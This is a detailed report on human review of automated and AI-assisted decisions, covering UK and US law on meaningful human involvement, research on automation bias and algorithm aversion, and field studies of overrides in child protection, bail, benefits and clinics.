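Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful involvement.

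Since 5 February 2026, British agencies have been allowed to leave many significant decisions to a computer. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An agency that automates such a decision must give people information about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records, which would matter for disability benefits.

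The details come from the data protection regulator, the ICO. Under its draft guidance of 31 March 2026, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can actually affect the outcome
- have the ability to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
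- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should check every decision about a person, because spot checks let some cases through with nobody looking at them. The review must come before the organisation applies the decision, and the organisation should record what the reviewer did. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement in its later decisions. The Dutch clerks who entered student-grant forms while the computer decided would fail this test, although they handled every case.

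The guidance is still a draft, which the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes as a consultation text that will inform a statutory code of practice. In *AI and recruitment the ICO is watching*, Edwin Coe expected a final version before the end of 2026. The code was still forthcoming in November, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026).

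The ICO also found that most employers using automated recruitment tools believed that their hiring managers made the decisions and the tools only helped, but the evidence suggested otherwise, according to its *Meaningful human involvement*. In its case study, a tool labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, while it considers that the green candidates get meaningful human involvement from the same manager in the same recruitment round.

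I think this case-by-case approach is right, because a rejected candidate doesn't benefit from the care a manager took with someone else's application. It is also demanding, because an employer can't prove compliance by pointing to its training or to a policy that requires managers to read everything.

### What a claimant loses when a person takes part

Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that Britain's new safeguards don't cover decisions in which a person meaningfully took part, even if an AI system materially influenced the result. If a computer refuses a claim, the claimant has a data protection right to demand human intervention, but if an officer refuses it after reading a fraud score, the claimant must rely on the ordinary routes of challenge.

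Huq looks for extra protection in an older rule of public law. In 1976 the House of Lords ruled against a minister who had tried to force the council in Tameside, in northern England, to go ahead with a plan to abolish its grammar schools. Lord Diplock considered that the minister had not adequately informed himself. Under the rule, a public authority must ask itself the right legal question and take reasonable steps to get the information it needs to answer it. Huq argues that an authority which relies heavily on an AI recommendation should therefore check whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as inquire into the facts of the case.

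Such an inquiry could find errors that an officer can't see from single cases. The DWP's analysis of flags by age group is an example, and the department would have the duty to carry it out.

But no court has yet adopted Huq's argument. The existing standard is also generous to public authorities, since judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries it made. The legal scholar Paul Craig has questioned whether this standard is strict enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq thinks it can be, because the more an official relies on a system, the more central information about its reliability becomes to a rational decision.

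### Four American approaches

In the United States, human oversight rules come mainly from state legislatures and cover one sector at a time. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (Khan, 2026) surveyed these laws and bills in August and divided them into four categories.

| Category | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple human review | A person takes some part in the decision | Virginia's HB 1642, a 2025 law against leaving critical criminal justice decisions to AI without "human involvement" |
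| Worker-in-command | Workers control the system and can reject or change its output | The Right to Override Act, a 2025 federal bill for healthcare workers |
| Enhanced weight for workers' evaluation | A person investigates instead of relying on the score | Washington's SB 5956, a 2026 bill on school discipline |
| Protected functions | AI may not do certain tasks | Texas's SB 815, a 2025 law against using algorithms to deny healthcare benefits |

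A law that requires only "involvement" gives an employer little reason to ensure the review is good. Khan found an even weaker type of bill, under which any human review of a document such as a healthcare record, even a quick glance, exempts a business from disclosing that it used AI.

The bills that require a person to investigate come closer to what a claimant would want, but that requirement can be narrowed before a bill becomes law, as California's SB 947 shows. Its predecessor, SB 7, passed the legislature in 2025, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Crowell's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act* explains that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the new bill in February 2026 to meet the governor's objections. Khan described a version that covered decisions such as hiring, firing and promotion, and required a human reviewer to compile independent evidence about the worker.

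The governor signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers only discipline and termination. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If it relies "primarily" on one, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision, but that person may use the same data that produced the system's output. A manager could confirm a low productivity score by checking the keystroke log the software used to calculate it. That would catch an arithmetical error but wouldn't reveal that the employee had spent the week training a colleague.

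The sponsor's publicity also went from promising "independent verification" in the California State Senate's *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) to promising only "verification" in its *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), issued after the final vote.

The law still has some force. An employer can't use the output if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or if nobody can corroborate it. The employee must get written notice that the employer relied primarily on an automated system, with the name or contact details of someone to ask about it. If someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or did not rely primarily on the output. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, a small sum for a large company, but a court can also award damages. The law wouldn't help a benefits claimant,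 because it protects employees from their own employers.

### Would the officer's review count?

Suppose the officer has until Friday to decide on the flagged payment. On Tuesday she opens the claim, notices two addresses and rings the claimant. She knows roughly what the score measures and where it tends to go wrong. She can release the money on her own authority, and she writes down her findings and the reasons for her decision. This review would count under both the GDPR and the British test, even if she agreed with the flag and stopped the payment.

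Her oversight would look much more like a formality if her screen showed only the score and a "confirm" button, or if she had forty seconds for each case. It would also be a bad sign if she could stop a payment alone but needed a manager's signature to release one. She would still have some influence in theory, but the agency would have made it harder to disagree with the system than to agree.

A high rate of agreement is harder to interpret. If she stops 97 per cent of flagged payments, a court might infer, as in SCHUFA, that the score determines the decision. But a careful officer would also stop 97 per cent if the model were very accurate. Records of what she looked at would help distinguish these cases, so they are worth keeping.

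Suppose ninety flags arrive and the reviewer reads only thirty. Under the ICO's guidance, her careful review of those thirty doesn't count as human involvement in the other sixty. If the system stops those sixty payments by default, the agency has made sixty solely automated decisions. A later appeal doesn't change this, because it comes after the money has stopped. In Britain, the agency may be allowed to make such decisions if it gives the claimants the four safeguards. In the EU, it would need an exception to Article 22, most likely a national law that authorises the automated decision and protects the claimant.

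This creates a tension with the AI Act. Baum and Laux argued that the Act calls for a switch, a well-prepared person who can step in when a system goes wrong. An agency could have such a person and still make solely automated decisions in every case where that person did not step in. To satisfy both laws without relying on an exception, the agency needs someone who takes part in each significant decision and someone who can stop the system, though they need not be the same person.

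The employees who review cases referred by the British advances model don't know that a model selected them, so they can hardly understand its logic and limitations, as the ICO's draft guidance expects reviewers to do. Yet they judge the evidence themselves, without a score to defer to, and can approve the payment. Their review seems closer to the purpose of the test than that of a trained officer who sees the score and nearly always follows it. The department could argue that the model only selects who gets a review and that the employee decides who gets the money. If the ICO accepts that argument, it should specify in its final guidance how much a reviewer needs to know about a system whose output she never sees.

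## How reliably do people catch an AI system's mistakes?

An officer with all the training and authority the law requires can still stop an honest claimant's payment because she accepted a wrong score. Researchers usually study this by giving people a task and advice that is sometimes wrong, then counting how often they follow it. The results are easy to misread, because a reviewer who catches many of a system's errors can still leave an agency with more errors than it had before.

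### When review adds more errors than it removes

A reviewer can accept a wrong output, or she can make a *false override*, which means rejecting an output that was correct. Call the AI system's error rate *p*, the share of its errors that she catches *h*, and the share of its correct outputs that she rejects *f*. Her review removes errors in a share h × p of all cases and adds errors in a share f × (1 − p). It reduces the total only if

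h × p > f × (1 − p)

Suppose a benefits system decides 10,000 claims and gets 3 per cent of them wrong. An officer who reviews them all and catches half the errors corrects 150 out of 300. But she may also overturn some of the 9,700 correct decisions. If she overturns 1 per cent of those, she adds 97 errors, for a total of 247. If she overturns 2 per cent, she adds 194 and the total rises to 344, which is more than the system made without her. Her review reduces errors only if she overturns fewer than about 1.5 per cent of the correct decisions.

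The more accurate an AI system is, the harder it is for staff to improve on its decisions. A system with an error rate of 0.5 per cent makes only 50 errors in 10,000 claims. An officer who catches half of them reduces the total number of errors only if she wrongly overrides fewer than about 0.25 per cent of the correct decisions, or one in 400. If she wrongly overrode 1 per cent of them, the total would rise to about 125.

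The relevant error rate is the one among the outputs a reviewer checks. If she sees only fraud flags, half of them wrong, and catches half of the wrong ones, she can reject almost half of the sound ones without doing net harm. Checking flagged payments is therefore much easier to justify than rechecking every claim.

The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. If letting an AI error through does *k* times as much harm as a false override, review is worthwhile when k × h × p exceeds f × (1 − p). With k at 10, reviewing the 0.5 per cent system is worthwhile if the officer's false-override rate is below about 2.5 per cent. People will disagree about k. A claimant who wrongly loses an advance may miss the rent, while a British advance paid to the wrong person costs the department less than £600 on average. The department directly bears only the second loss, so it may choose a lower k than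 the claimant would.

The formula favours the reviewer in two other ways. It leaves out the cost of her time, and it assumes that each justified override produces the right decision. The second assumption must hold when the only choices are to pay or not to pay. But if the system has miscalculated an award, she may notice that the figure is wrong and replace it with another wrong figure.

Finally, the share of errors an officer catches (h) and the share of correct outputs she rejects (f) tend to rise and fall together, because a more suspicious officer rejects more outputs of both kinds. To catch more errors without rejecting more correct outputs, she needs to get better at telling them apart, for example by ringing the claimant.

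### Following wrong advice

Researchers call acting on wrong guidance from an automated system an *error of commission*. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes a careful way to measure it. The researcher records a person's own judgement, shows them the AI's advice, and counts how many correct first judgements become wrong. A cruder measure, used in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) for an experiment on parole decisions, is how often people agree with the system. Frequent agreement isn't proof of bias, either here or in the case of the officer who stops 97 per cent of flagged payments.

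*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used the before-and-after method with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The comparison group was 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

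In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could see the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages are of all trials in these rounds, including those in which the AI was right. In trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjustment for differences such as age and skill at the task.

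Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI may explain the gap, but say they can't prove it. The cadets took part in 2025, three years after the public, and all had volunteered. The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's record. They switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the public hardly distinguished between a tested adviser and one still in training. Neither group followed the AI much more than the human analyst, so some of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice.

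Professional experience only partly protects people from being misled by an AI system's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. The lower figure for each group is the value of h in the formula.

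These radiologists could evidently read mammograms, so an officer's skill at judging claims on her own doesn't show that she will judge them equally well with a score in front of her. Wrong advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnosis study in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than they had been unaided.

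### Missing what the system did not flag

An *error of omission* occurs when someone fails to act because the system raised no alert. The officer may be unable to avoid it. Suppose 200 of the benefits system's 300 errors are wrong flags and the other 100 are fraudulent claims that it passed. If she sees only the flags and catches half the wrong ones, she finds 100 of the 300 errors, so her overall h is a third. Even if she caught every wrong flag, her h would be only two-thirds.

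People also miss things in cases they do examine. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (2025) reports an experiment in which clinicians assessed three cases unaided and then six with an AI model. Some clinicians saw all the model's predictions, while others had some predictions withheld by the model. Withholding predictions reduced the overall harm from automation bias, but it led clinicians to miss more conditions that patients had. They may have taken the lack of a prediction as reassurance.

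*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that an AI model given a specific task may leave out an unexpected hazard it would otherwise have reported, and that a person who trusts the model is then in a poor position to notice the omission. For example, a benefits officer who asks for a summary of a claimant's income might get an accurate one that leaves out a letter about an imminent eviction.

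Omissions are harder to study than commissions. Kahn and colleagues could not measure them, because participants who received no recommendation had no chance to reconsider their answers.

### Losing concentration when errors are rare

An officer who reads 30 outputs a day from a system with a 3 per cent error rate will encounter about one error a day. At 0.5 per cent, she will encounter one roughly every seven working days. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation leaves people to watch for rare failures, which they are bad at, and deprives them of the practice they need to handle them.

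A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. So h, the reviewer's catch rate, probably isn't fixed. It may fall as the system improves, when the formula already allows her fewer false overrides. If her catch rate dropped from 50 to 25 per cent with the system that has a 0.5 per cent error rate, she could make at most about one false override in every 800 correct decisions before she added more errors than she removed.

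*Stuck on Suggestions* reports inconsistent evidence on whether time pressure makes people worse at catching an AI system's mistakes, and suggests that the effect depends on the task.

The EU AI Act's requirement that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias addresses only a small part of the problem. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports a survey in which 70 per cent of respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Someone who knows this may still be unable to tell which of today's 30 outputs is wrong.

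### The effort of disagreeing

Accepting an output usually takes one click, while rejecting it may mean finding the right answer or writing a justification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 participants as evidence that people correct fewer wrong suggestions when correction takes extra effort, but the experiment's results are more complicated than that.

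Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure "according to the AI", and the worker had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves so they could control the errors. Half the workers only had to mark wrong figures as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right ones.

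The workers with the extra task made fewer corrections. They accepted more wrong figures, which lowered h, but also rejected fewer correct ones, which lowered f. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent against 66, but did not differ when the researchers controlled for the workers' characteristics.

The balance between those effects depends on the error rate. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, a far higher rate than an agency would tolerate in a system that decides claims. At an error rate of 3 per cent, there would be many more correct outputs that people could wrongly override. If people behaved in the same way, requiring a little extra effort to override an output might then reduce the total number of mistakes. It would still be a bad idea where a missed error does much more harm than a false override.

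Beck and colleagues found that workers who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than enthusiasts. The sceptics missed fewer errors but rejected more correct figures, which helped them overall because most of the figures in the test were wrong. With a very accurate system, a sceptical officer might do worse than a trusting one.

Workers caught 82 per cent of spelling errors such as confused digits and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. In one table the AI's figure was right, but seeing why took specialist knowledge, and 79 per cent of workers rejected it. A benefits officer may similarly spot a mistyped date of birth but struggle to spot a mistake about how the savings rules apply to a jointly owned house.

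A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no meaningful effect, perhaps because it was small or because the workers were already trying. Whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong also made no difference.

### Rejecting good advice

*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgement, even when the algorithm is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues report it in about 45 per cent of all the easier trials with AI advice in both groups, far more often than automation bias. That count probably includes people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. The advice was right in only about half of these trials, so participants would otherwise have refused nearly all the good advice they received. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence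 in a first answer.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with a language model and some with only their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Having the model made little difference to the physicians' scores, even though the model on its own scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

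People may also undervalue a tool after seeing it fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed at one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then said how much they would pay to use the tool on a new diagram, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded.

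The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, so people relied less on a tool that failed more. But if the tool had kept succeeding at the same rate, each use would have been worth 45, 35 or 25 cents, so participants undervalued the most reliable tool most. Some of the undervaluing may come from ordinary caution about gambling, or from doubt about their own ability to write instructions for the tool.

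Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage people more than failures on hard ones. Bids were 23 cents after failures on the easy diagrams and 25 cents after the hard ones, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Current AI systems can do difficult work and still fail at something simple, so an officer who notices only how often a system fails may not learn which parts of its output to check. The experiment didn't test this directly, because participants never had to find errors in work they were about to use.

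### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

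The average conceals a sharp division. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, in which the AI was right 73 per cent of the time:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
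| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People reduced the error rate from 27 to 10 per cent with the birds, but raised it to 31 per cent with the hotel reviews because they wrongly overrode the system more often than they caught its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, the case for human review weakens as AI systems become more accurate than people, unless the reviewer has information that the system lacks.

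Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analysed 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. That finding is exploratory, but it suggests that asking an officer to ring the claimant may be more useful than asking her to repeat the model's assessment.

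### Passing on discrimination

The AI Act expects human oversight to protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that tested whether oversight prevents discrimination. The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan in 12 pairs, and was paid according to how a chosen applicant had performed in an earlier task.

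A third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "generic" model, which used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men. The rest had a "fair" model that used neither. The researchers warned the people with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, yet they followed it as readily as others followed the fair one. Participants without AI favoured women, and those with the generic model favoured men. The fair model removed the gender gap but not the preference for German applicants.

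Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless describe their participants as averse to algorithms. Even when the model clearly favoured one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following its advice. A reviewer can therefore reject many of a system's recommendations and still pass on its bias, because weak influence in the same direction adds up over many decisions. Participants' own preferences affected their choices as much with AI as without it. In interviews, some said that they represented their employer's perspective and that they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

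A reviewer may also apply different standards to different people. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave participants predictions about teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's, so there was no sign of automation bias. But they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The researchers call this *selective adherence*. They didn't find it when they repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants soon after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert.

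Selective adherence would not show up in an agency's averages. Officers who catch half of all wrong flags might catch 70 per cent of the wrong flags on one group and 30 per cent on another.

### From the laboratory to the office

Many of the people in these experiments had little reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's online task marketplace for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no automation bias used experts on tasks that suited them, and the evidence of bias was much weaker in studies that found it among experts doing realistic work. Dratsch's radiologists are an important exception. Trained staff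 probably catch more mistakes than crowdworkers on average, but a professional qualification doesn't guarantee that they will.

The high error rates in experiments may bias the results the other way. More than half of Beck's scored figures were wrong, as were about half of Kahn's recommendations and 30 per cent of Dratsch's later suggestions. Researchers need plenty of errors to get a useful result from a short session. An officer who meets an error once a week finds it harder to stay alert, so she may catch a smaller share than an equally able person would in a laboratory.

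Experiments are also brief. Beck and colleagues point out that ten tables may be too few to show the effects of fatigue. They are also too few for someone to learn a system's patterns, as an officer might after a year of seeing it flag people who have just moved house. Participants also couldn't phone anyone. The experiments mostly test whether people can judge the same information better than a machine, although much of the case for frontline discretion rests on information that the machine doesn't have. On the other hand, participants aren't under pressure from a manager to clear a queue of cases by a deadline.

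In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, a computer classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is evidence that the doctors didn't copy the chatbot's output wholesale, but it doesn't show how many of its mistakes they caught.

Outside a laboratory, it may be unclear what counts as a mistake. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of fairness in hiring, where an overseer and the system's provider may reasonably disagree about which outcome is fair. Without an agreed right answer, nobody can be certain that the AI caused the overseer to make a mistake. The paper concludes that expert testimony is for now the only workable way to prove automation bias in a legal dispute.

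Even where there is a right answer, an agency can't calculate h or f from its ordinary records, which show how many outputs its officers rejected but not how many errors they missed. To estimate the missed errors, someone would have to investigate a sample of the outputs the officers accepted.

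## Do staff overrides improve decisions in real workplaces?

Researchers who study overrides at work avoid the artificial conditions of a laboratory, but they have to estimate what would have happened if the employee had followed the system, because usually nobody tried its recommendation.

### Child-protection screeners who saw wrong scores

Child-protection hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016, the county began showing them a risk score. The score runs from 1 to 20 and estimates how likely it is that the children will be removed from home or reported again. If the estimate for removal is 18 or higher, an investigation is "mandatory", although staff can decline one with a supervisor's approval.

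For some time, a fault made the system read certain records as zeros, so some of the scores staff saw were wrong. The county was open about the fault, so *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) could compare those scores with the correct ones.

Staff decisions followed the correct score more closely than the displayed one. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff ordered investigations in almost 60 per cent of cases where the score was too low, compared with about 30 per cent of the rest. Their suspicions were often justified, as investigators opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose score had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

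Staff were worse at spotting false alarms. When the displayed score was too high, they investigated about as often as when it was correct, except at the top of the scale. They declined to investigate 43 per cent of the reports the system had wrongly marked as mandatory, compared with 34 per cent of all mandatory reports. A benefits officer who reviews fraud flags deals only with possible false alarms, so the Allegheny results are less encouraging for her than they first appear.

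De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still open the records behind the score and had learned the job before the score existed. Recruits who have always worked with a score might do worse. The study also looked back at past decisions, and most of the wrong scores were only slightly wrong. Even a "correct" score is a prediction that may turn out to be false.

Some evidence suggests that staff also made the process fairer. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research on Allegheny that found decisions based on the score alone would have been racially biased and that staff reduced the bias through overrides. But the score-only decisions are hypothetical, because the county never let the score decide alone. A smaller racial gap in investigations also doesn't prove that staff investigated the right families. When De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before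 and after the tool was introduced, they found only a slight fall in investigations of Black children and a slight rise for white children. Both findings could be true if staff stopped the tool from widening an existing gap.

### A randomised trial of a similar tool

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports stronger evidence from a randomised trial with 4,681 cases in another American child-protection agency. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For randomly selected families, the team could look up a score for the risk that a child would enter foster care. Teams were free to ignore the score, and they consulted it in at least 73 per cent of decisions where it was available.

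Children in the group with access to the score had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families overall. The teams achieved this by picking out more of the children who were in fact at risk of harm, not by following the score, since they investigated high-scoring children no more often than before. Their notes suggest that they spent more of the discussion on matters the score left out, such as family structure and recent changes at home. The gains were largest in complicated cases.

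Grimon and Mills suggest that the score estimated how much danger a child was in, while the team had to decide how much good another investigation would do. A family with a long record might score highly even though one more visit would change little.

The trial shows that the tool helped people who were free to depart from it. It doesn't directly show that this freedom helped, because both groups had it. To test that, Grimon and Mills would have needed a third group in which decisions followed the score alone, which was legally and practically impossible. They simulated those decisions instead, and estimated that teams with the tool would probably have been both more accurate and fairer. The simulation is useful but weaker evidence than the trial itself. The evidence on race is also limited, because Black children made up only 4 per cent of the sample.

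### Bail judges and hiring managers

American judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, often with an algorithm's advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large city on the East Coast. The judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

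A judge might override the algorithm only because she is more lenient than its designers. To separate leniency from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores. The effect of her discretion is then

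ΔM = M(judge) − M(algorithm)

where M is the share of released defendants who miss a court date or are arrested again. If ΔM is above zero, her overrides made the outcome worse.

Nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues could therefore use the defendants released by the most lenient judges to estimate how those detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

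They found that overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent made override decisions that were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

Better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and had similar years of experience, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the worse judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also reacted more to vivid events. After hearing a case in which somebody had been arrested for serious violence while on release, they detained more unrelated low-risk defendants.

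These judges had little chance to learn anything new because they usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted under five minutes. Their only lawful aim was to limit misconduct while releasing most people, so departing from an accurate prediction was hard to justify. Child-protection teams, by contrast, can have a good reason to depart from a risk score, such as thinking that a visit wouldn't help.

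Angelova and colleagues could estimate how many good judges there were, but their figures for each judge were too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably. This makes it hard to reserve the power to override for the best tenth of judges. Most agencies have far less data on each employee than this court had on each judge.

Public pressure doesn't seem to improve judges' decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges followed advice to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before a contested election, but misconduct hardly changed. A recommendation may also affect which decisions a judge feels able to make. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared cases with and without a recommendation and found that advice to be lenient increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 per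 cent. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge expects from certain decisions. A judge may, for instance, expect less blame for a release that the algorithm endorsed.

Angelova and colleagues cite a similar finding in recruitment. In a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, managers who often overrode recommendations based on job tests ended up with worse hires. Those managers might have had harder jobs to fill, so the finding doesn't prove that each override was a mistake.

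### Unused overrides in Poland and fraud findings in Michigan

Staff who have the power to override a computer's decision may rarely use it. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computerised questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the assigned profile but hardly ever did, so it is unclear whether overrides would have improved decisions. Poland dropped the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system's legal basis.

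Michigan went further and let a computer make fraud findings by itself. The state's unemployment agency launched the system, MiDAS, in October 2013 to compare what claimants had told the agency with what employers reported. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS could spread them evenly across the weeks. Someone who worked in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in March could appear to have been earning while claiming.

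MiDAS sent such claimants a questionnaire, often through an online account that they had stopped checking when their benefits ended. If they didn't answer within ten days, the system could determine that they had committed fraud without any employee making a decision. They then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

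The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015. It later reversed most of the findings that MiDAS had made alone, and a smaller but still large share of those in which an employee had played some part.

The employees' involvement may not explain the difference, because the two groups of cases weren't comparable. The agency didn't choose at random which cases went to staff. A claimant who answered the questionnaire may have been more likely to reach an employee, and would also have left an explanation on file. "Some part" could mean anything from a proper inquiry to a quick click. A reversal also doesn't always mean the claimant was honest, since the agency may only have lacked proof of intent.

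Still, by the break-even formula, even a mediocre reviewer should do more good than harm when most accusations are wrong. But many wrong accusations stood despite human involvement, which suggests that employees often relied on the same misleading wage data as the computer.

### Generative AI in clinics

Newer studies look at generative AI, which gives staff written advice instead of a score. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a large randomised trial in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics between April and July 2025. They randomly gave 52 of 103 clinical officers an assistant that read their notes and commented on diagnosis and treatment. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and do much of the work of doctors in Kenya. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now well behind newer ones.

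Treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2 per cent of patients whose officers had the assistant and 2.0 per cent of other patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the assistant, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The assistant improved the officers' written notes.

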